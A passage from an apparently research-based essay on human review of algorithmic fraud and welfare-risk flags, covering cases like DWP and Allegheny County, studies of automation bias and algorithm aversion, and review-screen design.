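
Both statements can be true. The reviews are Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a case flagged as at risk may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. If a model selects a claim, and an employee then finds signs of fraud and passes it to investigators, the model hasn't referred it *directly*. The advances model also falls outside DWP's wording, because it sends a request to an employee who decides whether to pay. Yet the same reply listed Targeted Case Reviews among DWP's work against fraud, error and debt.

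Both systems would fall under a rule that covered any model influencing which claims staff examine, but not under one limited to models that refer people for fraud investigation. The European Commission's draft guidelines are closer to the broader rule, since they treat a fraud flag as consequential even if a person decides the case.

A review can be distressing whatever DWP calls it. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old claimant it calls Jane. DWP has repeatedly started reviews of her claim since August 2024, even though her GP had warned that she was a suicide risk. It is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but twice began a new one sooner. The article doesn't suggest that a model selected her, and staff could equally have done so. Her distress came from being selected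 repeatedly, which a rule limited to fraud investigations wouldn't cover.

### The decisions that need an accountable person

At least six decisions either shape a system before a reviewer sees a flag or determine how long it stays in use. Each needs a named person who must justify it and has the power to change it.

| Decision | What the person should have to justify | A case where it mattered |
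|---|---|---|
| Target | That the recorded outcome measures what the organisation wants to find | DWP counts every refused advance as a correct referral, even if the refusal was wrong |
| Data source | That the records are accurate enough for this purpose | HMRC inferred where parents lived from their travel records |
| Features | That each one is relevant, and that its effect on different groups is acceptable | Rotterdam used hobbies and mental health history |
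| Threshold | How many innocent people it will affect, and who will review the flags | Amsterdam's pilot probably flagged too many people at 0.56 |
| Move from pilot to full use | That the pilot succeeded, and that its safeguards will remain | HMRC dropped its payroll check and had no single senior owner for the scheme |
| Withdrawal | What result would end its use, and who can order that | Amsterdam's alderman stopped the pilot when its manager wanted another year |

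Choosing a target includes deciding whom to look for. According to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, claimants received £4 billion less than they were entitled to over the same period that DWP overpaid £9.5 billion. An agency could also build a model to find underpaid people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on Smart Check, asked why the city didn't look for residents who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

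Withdrawing a system is easy to neglect, because one that is no longer worth using may not cause an obvious crisis. DWP told MPs that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, though it credits its wider improvements in fraud controls with preventing much more. Advances come to about £0.8 billion a year. Someone at DWP should have to decide whether the model's direct saving justifies referring older applicants too often, and should set a date to reconsider.

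The same person could be responsible for all six. That person might become a scapegoat, as Green fears front-line staff will, but it is fairer to blame someone who set the threshold than someone who had to work with it.

### What approval does for the person wrongly flagged

The main objection to the fourth view is that approving a system does nothing for someone it wrongly flags. Suppose a council debates the fraud system from the earlier example, sees good evidence and votes for it. The system will still flag 4,995 honest payments. A tenant whose rent payment is one of them needs somebody to release the money, even if the error rate is within the agreed limit. Green's two stages are for deciding whether to use a system, and they don't determine whether a particular flag is right.

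Supporters can reply that an organisation should both oversee the system's design and use and review individual cases. Green rejects simply removing human oversight, and an agency could require a working appeal route before approving a system. The reply is persuasive because individual remedies also work poorly on their own.

The Independent Case Examiner, which deals with complaints that DWP hasn't resolved, upheld two of Jane's. It ordered DWP to pay her £250 for wrong advice about service charges, and later recommended £100 because DWP had ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team. Neither finding dealt with why DWP kept selecting her for review. Another review had already begun by the day of the second finding, when DWP finally told her that she would face no more. Someone responsible for selection could have made staff check the six-month gap and any doctor's warning before opening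 a review.

Combining the two also brings back Green's worry that the promise of a human check will make a bad system easier to approve. The body that approves the system should therefore look at measured results from reviewers working with real caseloads, and reject the system if those results aren't good enough. Once the system is running, the person responsible for it should see which decisions reviewers and appeal bodies overturn. Each override corrects only one case, so 300 similar ones are a good reason to drop a feature or raise the threshold.

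## Do reviewers notice when the system is wrong?

The first view needs reviewers who catch the system's mistakes, and Green's main argument for the fourth is that they usually don't. Most of the research treats this as one question, but a reviewer can fail in at least three ways:

- **Missing an error.** She upholds a false flag because nothing about it seems wrong to her.
- **Seeing an error but not acting.** She doubts the flag and upholds it anyway, perhaps because an override means more work or an awkward talk with her manager.
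- **Overriding a correct output.** She clears someone who really was committing fraud.

Better information may help a reviewer who misses errors, but it does little for one who is afraid to act on her doubts.

### Professionals given fair and biased advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether experienced staff resist biased advice. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and graded men and Germans higher. The "fair"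 models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if they chose well. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

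The warning seems to have had no effect. The professionals followed the generic advice as often as the fair advice, and rated the two equally fair afterwards. But they followed neither closely. Even when a model strongly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

That small influence was enough to pass on bias. With the generic model, the professionals chose Italians less often. They favoured women when they worked without AI, but this preference disappeared with the fair model. According to the report's summary, the generic model turned the preference for women into a bias against them, but the detailed results show a clear reversal only among male professionals.

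They also lost money by ignoring good advice:

| | Average loan repayment (points) | Average sums completed by the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Generic AI, actual choices | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, if they had always followed it | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI, actual choices | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair AI, if they had always followed it | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The models' advantage is probably exaggerated, because they were tested on the same applicants they had learned from. Still, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The researchers did not find automation bias.

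The experiment is therefore good evidence that people override useful outputs. It also shows that a system's bias can carry over into human decisions, but not whether the professionals missed the bias or knew about it and did nothing. They were given the warning, but their fairness ratings suggest that many didn't take it in.

It is a weaker guide to fraud work, because the professionals saw only facts the model already had and couldn't phone anyone. They were also choosing between two strangers, using advice that was usually helpful. A fraud reviewer decides whether to clear one person, and most of the flags she sees are wrong.

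### Errors that reviewers don't see

Reviewers can miss a lot when nothing prompts them to look. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. Each reviewed one applicant's bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. The reviewers didn't know that AI agents had forged every file by replacing the real holder's name, address and account numbers.

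The reviewers raised a concern that came from the forgery in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%). All 14 involved mismatched numbers. Reviewers raised the mismatch in 9 of 23 judgements when an account number changed within one file, but in only 5 of 78 when they had to compare two files to see it. They also complained about odd-looking backgrounds that were the same in the genuine statements.

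The study had three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, so it can't establish a general detection rate. It measured missed errors in cases that nobody had flagged, so its results apply more to frauds that a system misses than to false flags. Fraud reviewers know they should be suspicious, though they may not know what to suspect.

False flags are more like the false matches used in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), which were pairs of photographs of different people that commercial face recognition software would have accepted as the same person. The 801 participants, who had no training, each judged nine false matches and three true ones, with no time limit.

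Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that the software made only at its loosest security setting, but 21% of those that survived a much stricter one. This suggests that the false matches left at a strict setting are the ones people find hardest to recognise. Raising a fraud threshold may similarly leave reviewers with the honest customers who look most like fraudsters. Strict settings can still be worthwhile because they leave far fewer false matches. Ten million comparisons of different people would produce about 9,000 false matches in the loosest band and 90 in the strictest. If these error rates held throughout, reviewers would wrongly accept about 765 in the loosest band and 19 in the strictest.

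The participants also failed to confirm a third of the true matches. They never saw the software's decision, so automation bias can't explain any of these mistakes. If they had known that the software had found a match, they might have accepted more of the false ones.

Evidence also comes from real decisions that hurt people. In Los Angeles, court staff check debt collectors' requests for default judgments, which let a collector win because the debtor hasn't responded. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. They found that the court should have refused 4% of them outright and reduced the amount in 10%.

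The audit can't show whether staff missed these defects or noticed and accepted them. No algorithm had flagged the debtors, but the work otherwise resembles a benefit review because the file is long, time is short and the person concerned usually says nothing. In a separate experiment with 66 law students, those with an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without one.

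### Doubts that reviewers don't act on

Experimenters usually record only the final answer, so it is hard to measure how often people see an error and let it stand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Some may have seen the mistake and left it, while others may have looked less carefully once they knew that finding one would mean more work.

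*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. It compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone switched from their own answer to a wrong recommendation. The rate was 3.9% in one sample and 9.0% in the other.

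Those rates are low, but a fraud reviewer normally knows about the flag before she opens the file, so she may never form an opinion of her own to defend.

Pressure from an employer may matter more than effort. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals discussed how they made decisions. They generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common this is. But a fraud reviewer has a reason to uphold a flag she doubts if her manager counts missed frauds and never hears about wrongly blocked customers.

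*Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) covers anti-fraud work in US federal agencies. Ugale, who directs the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-profit that works on public spending, distinguishes flaws in a model from the habits of the examiners who use it. Examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score, or be drawn to patterns of fraud they already know. Ugale regards these habits as predictable effects of deciding under pressure, and wants agencies to run pilots and audits that examine how staff use a tool as well as how accurate the model is.

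The habit of looking for familiar patterns is especially troublesome because it can lead reviewers both to uphold wrong flags and to dismiss correct ones. An examiner might uphold a flag on an honest claimant whose file resembles last year's fraud, and clear a fraudster using a new method.

### Correct outputs that reviewers reject

Earlier research had found that people can make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

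The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone outperformed people alone. Where people alone did better, adding AI tended to improve the result further. This meta-analysis measures overall performance, so it doesn't show which kind of failure caused the losses. It suggests that review helps when the reviewer contributes something the model lacks, as the first view also assumes.

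Reviewers may also choose which advice to accept according to their own prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, looked for this in three Dutch experiments on decisions about teachers' contracts. People did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert in any of the experiments. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

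The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence, so the evidence for it is weaker for officials than for people in general. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might return once the scandal fades from memory.

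*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the recommendations they rejected were wrong. In a separate study of sentencing, the defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. Some of those facts may be relevant to a sentence, but race shouldn't be.

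People may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. A fraud team with that habit would tend to override correct flags and leave incorrect ones in place.

### The child-welfare screeners who corrected wrong scores

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from real decisions made with the Allegheny County child-welfare tool that Green mentions. The county's hotline screeners decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, the tool scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score was 18 or more, a screener could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

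The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong inputs into the tool, often zeros in place of real records. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

The screeners didn't follow the tool blindly, because cases with the same displayed score had different chances of being investigated. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that band. Screeners were about as likely to investigate a case that should have required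 a supervisor's approval to reject whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. In most bands, they investigated overscored cases about as often as correctly scored ones. The exception was at the top of the scale, where they investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as needing approval to reject, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

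This difference matters for fraud work, where a false flag is a score that is too high. The Allegheny result is very encouraging about catching frauds that the system underrates, but only mildly encouraging for honest people it has flagged. The comparison with fraud isn't exact, because a family whose score was too high might still have needed help, and the researchers' benchmark was the corrected score, which could also be wrong.

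The screeners may not have noticed that any score was wrong. If they judged each call mainly on its own evidence, their decisions would have followed the true risk anyway. This makes no difference to the family, but it means that good decisions on individual cases didn't necessarily show the county that the tool was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, but might also have trusted that summary and stopped checking the original records.

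The screeners had several things that laboratory subjects usually lack:

- **Evidence from outside the model.** They had heard the caller describe what was happening.
- **The correct records.** The tool might have counted no earlier reports about a family, but the screener could open the county's database and find three.
- **Practice without a score.** They had done this work before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read the records themselves.
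- **Permission to disagree.** They could override most scores freely, and a supervisor could approve the rest.

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had neither of the first two, and their work experience did little to help them guess how fast a stranger could add. The study can't show which of the four mattered most. The third could also disappear over time, as people who have never worked without a score replace staff who learned the job without one.

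Other research suggests the setting makes a large difference. A randomised trial of an algorithm-assisted advising programme at Georgia State University, also cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, estimated that about two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm didn't have. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and no evidence of it in four others. All four recruited experts for tasks that matched their work. Several of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and good reason to finish quickly.

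Green's argument is therefore too sweeping if it means that people can't correct algorithms. But it is a fair criticism of many real review jobs, which lack the practice and outside evidence that the Allegheny screeners had. HMRC took away both when it turned to temporary staff and dropped its payroll check.

### A queue in which most flags are wrong

No study here measures how fraud reviewers handle real flags. The face-matching experiment has the most similar mix of cases, as three-quarters of its matches were false, compared with about 86% of the flags in the worked example of rare fraud. Its participants leaned towards answering "different people", and the researchers warn that the mix may have caused this. In the galaxy-sorting experiment, by contrast, people did worse on whichever kind of image was more common. It is therefore hard to predict whether a long run of false flags would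 make fraud reviewers better or worse at clearing honest people.

Zeimarani and colleagues simulated a bank and assumed that its analysts wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments, and catch 85% of account takeovers but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorised the payment. They say they did not calibrate these figures against real reviews. Applying their scam figures and the face-matching results to the 5,795 flags shows how much the outcome depends on the figures used.

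| Borrowed accuracy | Honest payments blocked, out of 4,995 | Frauds let through, out of 800 | Share of upheld flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated analysts reviewing scams | 150 | 360 | 75% |
| Face reviewers, loosest setting | 425 | 264 | 56% |
| Face reviewers, strictest setting | 1,049 | 264 | 34% |

The people in the middle row were almost four times as likely to reject a true match as to accept a false one. Fraud reviewers with the same error rates would seem lenient, but the honest payments they blocked would still outnumber the frauds they let through, because the queue contains so many more honest payments. Reviewers with the bottom row's error rates would clear nearly four-fifths of the false flags, but about two-thirds of the flags they upheld would still be wrong.

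A wrong assumption about reviewers can also undermine an agency's plans. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the main US food-benefit programme, and assumes that staff successfully correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. If they correct fewer, only 24 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors, even when ordinary human review supplements the AI. That combined method is more vulnerable to failed corrections than to errors the AI never flags, because an unflagged case can still go to ordinary review but a flagged one isn't reviewed again.

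## What allows a reviewer to disagree with the system

The Allegheny screeners could correct wrong scores because they had evidence the tool lacked, knew the work and were mostly free to disagree. An agency could try to create those conditions on purpose. In its 2025 analysis, the EDPS warns against taking them for granted and lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight, including that reviewers have the authority to override a system, that explanations help them oversee it, and that their intentions suit the job. One condition can't make up for the lack of another, so more time does little for a reviewer whose manager forbids overrides.

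### Information

Fraud systems often show the reviewer a risk score with an explanation, usually a list of the facts that affected the score most. For an online order, a new delivery address that raised the score might appear in red, and a long purchase history that lowered it might appear in green.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether explanations help reviewers. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed real orders from an online retailer that the model was unsure about. They worked first with the order data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts and retailer under more realistic conditions. The first trial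 had raised the share of fraudulent orders from the real 15% to 50%. The second kept the real share, used 500 orders per condition, and let analysts escalate doubtful orders to a senior colleague. It also included sham explanations made of random or irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per order, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 | Honest orders rejected, 2022 | Escalated, 2022 |
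|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 19% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 12% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 | 8–12% | 2.6–3.2% |
| Data, score and sham explanation | – | – | 81–83% | 56–62 | 10% | 1.2–1.6% |

In the 2021 study, the score made analysts faster but no more accurate than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, though this could have been chance. In the 2022 study, the score made analysts both faster and more accurate. Explanations only slowed them down, and sham explanations did about as well as real ones.

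Accuracy is a poor measure here, because an analyst who approved every order would have been right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They weighted a missed fraud almost four times as heavily as a wrongly rejected order of the same value. The loss was 9.5% with data alone, 8.9% with the score and 9.7% to 11.6% with real explanations, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

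Analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time with a real explanation. Their accuracy did not rise with their confidence, which is a problem when their job is to question the system. However, the study had only three analysts, and they went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

Showing the score also cut escalations by more than half. The retailer would count that as time saved, but a senior analyst handling an escalated case might phone the customer, so some honest customers may have lost their only chance to explain.

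In a later, larger trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 security analysts 25 emails each that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent and a short justification, while a control group saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works for Microsoft, switched the verdict on some of them and wrote a plausible justification to match.

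When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the danger, compared with 17% of the control group. When it wrongly condemned a harmless email, 54% of those who saw its verdict judged the email malicious, compared with 48% of the control group. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp accusations. But each analyst saw only one false accusation, and by a rough calculation the true effect could be between a 13-percentage-point decrease in these errors and a 25-point increase. The trial also can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the verdict. The result for wrongly cleared emails is a strong warning, but the trial leaves open how much a false accusation sways a reviewer.

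Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. A list of six influential facts can show an analyst why a score is high but not whether the order is fraudulent. "Flight out, no flight back" is more useful because one phone call may settle the question.

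The analysts in the 2022 trial similarly asked for explanations they could check against the rest of the data, and for a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations that linked the evidence into a path rather than ones that listed separate features. That study measured opinions rather than decisions, and the fraud analysts' misplaced confidence shows how much the two can differ.

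Some cases may get no usable explanation. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports that proper tests of the explanations could be built for only some cases, and recommends reporting whose cases lack such tests.

### Order

People who see a number first tend to adjust from it instead of starting with the evidence, an effect called anchoring. One remedy is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the system's output.

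Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. In one case, a supposed AI system's assessment contradicted the statements. Of those who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

The advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their own. Only 43% were right at this step, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group. Of the 74 people who had judged first, 32 gave the right answer and only 10 agreed with the AI, so the other 32 must have chosen a "medium" probability of guilt. A benefits reviewer could hedge in the same way by leaving a suspension in place while she thinks about it. A second experiment with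 260 people also found that wrong advice removed the benefit of judging first.

An agency therefore has to keep the first judgement on record and use it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person or a committee examine cases where the human and the AI disagree.

Judging first also has drawbacks. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors difficult cases and an AI that was good at diagnosing them. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who judged first, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI-first group also scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. Over the 5,795 flags in the worked example, that would add between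 92 and 148 hours to the original 483.

Judging a case before seeing the system's output protects people from wrong outputs but loses some of the benefit of right ones. It should therefore work better in a fraud queue, where most flags are wrong, than in a clinic with an accurate AI.

Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing, because it interrupts someone who is about to accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants in which three such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, especially among people who enjoy mental effort. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance*, the designs also made people less willing to accept correct advice. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent, and three forcing designs failed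 to reduce bias. The method is promising, but an agency shouldn't assume it will work on its own staff.

### Time and skill

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone, then with an AI two weeks later, and were under time pressure for half the images. About 7% of the time, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger because the experts relied more on the AI.

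A hurried benefits reviewer also loses the time to phone the claimant. At ten minutes a case, the time Amarasinghe and colleagues allowed for an escalated order, one person could handle 45 cases in a 7.5-hour day. The 5,795 flags would then take that person about 26 weeks instead of 13. An agency that limits reviewers to this pace has to hire more people or flag fewer cases, or the queue will grow.

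Pathologists who were more experienced, or more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. But EDPS cites a study of 27 radiologists in which wrong AI suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience. In the phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught more malicious emails than their seniors, probably because junior staff do this work more often. Recent practice at the task may matter more than seniority.

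The EDPS also cites research suggesting that people who see a system fail during training show less automation bias afterwards. For HMRC's travel matches, training could include the case files of a parent who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin, and of one who really did move abroad.

### Authority

The evidence on reviewers' authority to disagree comes mainly from real programmes. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

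In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, the welfare agency compared people's reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume, a problem that a better screen would have done little to fix.

Agencies can also discourage disagreement by making it more work. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that reviewers may have to justify disagreeing with a system more fully than agreeing with it. For example, officials need another person's approval to change a rating from RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Agudo and colleagues cite figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the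 inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. In their first experiment, by contrast, only 17% of participants went along with the wrong assessment.

The approval rule may not be the cause, since officials probably don't know how often the tool is wrong. Still, an agency can easily remove the imbalance by requiring the same explanation for upholding a flag as for rejecting it.

Reviewers also need a way to challenge the system as a whole. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, calls for a formal power to "stop the line", which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. A reviewer who has just cleared her twentieth Belfast parent could then stop the matching before it reaches hundreds more. If the halt is a mistake, some fraud goes unflagged until someone restarts the system.

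### A second reviewer

The checklist also asks for two people to review serious decisions independently. Suppose each reviewer upholds 20% of false flags, and the agency acts only if both uphold the flag. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would uphold 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of false flags.

Some cases are hard for everyone, however. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a formula for a software builder and a checker that fits two reviewers equally well:

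chance that both fail = product of their average failure rates + covariance

The covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to fail on the same cases. If each reviewer wrongly upholds 5% of easy false flags and 35% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, each reviewer's average error rate is still 20%. But both reviewers wrongly uphold (0.05² + 0.35²) / 2 = 6.25% of false flags. If the second reviewer copies the first, that rises to 20%. Requiring both reviewers to uphold a flag also lets more fraud through. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of frauds, together they release 36%.

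A second reviewer may also find it harder to contradict a colleague than a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. Hiding the first reviewer's answer avoids this problem.

Extra opinions can also make people too sceptical. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments and found that always showing a second opinion next to the AI's advice reduced overreliance but led people to reject more good advice. Letting people choose when to ask for a colleague's opinion avoided this side effect in some cases.

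### Practice and planted cases

Airport-style X-ray screening uses Threat Image Projection to keep operators alert and measure what they miss. The software inserts a fictional weapon or other threat into the images at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the operator whether they caught it. The EDPS checklist recommends planting similar anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions.

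A benefits agency could build a test file by taking an old case with a well-established outcome, changing the identifying details and attaching a false fraud flag. It would then count how many reviewers clear the claimant. It should plant real fraud cases too, because a reviewer who clears everybody would otherwise get a perfect score. Planted files must never trigger a real letter or payment.

False flags are already common in a fraud queue, so planting a few more won't make reviewers much more alert. Planted errors are useful because the agency knows the right answer, which it often never learns for real cases. But it takes many of them to measure a reviewer's miss rate precisely. If she misses 4 of 20, her true miss rate could plausibly be between 6% and 44%. With 20 misses out of 100, the range narrows to about 13% to 29%. Team results are therefore safer to use than a ranking of individuals.

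Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. If later audits show that reviewers miss 40% of the system's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. Reviewers then tend to make the same mistakes as the system, and the planted cases overstate how well they catch its real errors.

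The checklist also recommends periodically testing people without the system to see whether they can still do the work themselves. The EDPS's 2025 analysis gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged and the pilots struggled to fly the aircraft by hand. The example illustrates the risk but doesn't establish how often an agency's reviewers should practise.

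### How much evidence the checklist has behind it

The EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. The checklist cites no studies directly and refers readers to the 2025 analysis. The amount of evidence for its main recommendations varies widely.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Show confidence scores and plain-language reasons | Experiments, with discouraging results for explanations in fraud review |
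| Train people on known failures | Experimental research on the control of industrial processes |
| Use two independent reviewers for grave decisions | Experiments on second opinions, with mixed results |
| Limit each person's workload | Indirect, since experiments on time pressure don't test quotas |
| Plant anomalies | Established practice in X-ray screening |
| State the power to override in the job description | Cases such as the Polish job centres |
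| Test people without the system | Mostly judgement |
| Let operators halt the whole system | Judgement |
| Rotate people between tasks | Judgement |

Checklist items that rest on judgement can still be sensible. It is clear without a randomised trial that a reviewer who fears punishment will hesitate to override the system. It is more surprising that the checklist doesn't have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output. The 2025 analysis suggests this step, and it has more experimental support than most of the items included.

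### A review screen for a suspended benefit

Suppose an agency has suspended a parent's benefit because airline data show a flight out of Belfast and no return. The reviewer's screen could present the case in three stages.

| Stage | Shows | Hides | Asks | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look | Travel, payroll and address records, recent letters and calls, and known gaps such as "no land-border data" | The flag, the suspension, and sensitive details that don't bear on residence | Does the parent live in the UK, live abroad, or is it unclear? | Her answer and reason, which she can't edit later |
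| The flag | "Flight out, no flight back", a link to the record, and how often such matches have proved right | Any other reviewer's opinion | What else could explain this, and what would settle it? | The explanations she considered and any call she made |
| Decision | Her first answer and any new evidence | Any other reviewer's opinion | Restart the benefit, keep it suspended, or restart it while enquiries continue? | The decision, the reason, the time taken and any change of mind |

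Hiding the flag from reviewers works only if some of the files belong to people the system never flagged, as with DWP's control group. If one file in five came from unflagged people, the queue would be 25% longer.

The question about other explanations responds to a criticism in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), which argues that even forcing designs explain only the machine's decision. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026), a paper on healthcare billing, proposes that an AI could draft competing explanations, point out missing context and suggest questions for the investigator. For this parent, the draft might list a move abroad, a cancelled trip and a return by land. Such drafts can be wrong or incomplete, so the reviewer still needs to see the original records.

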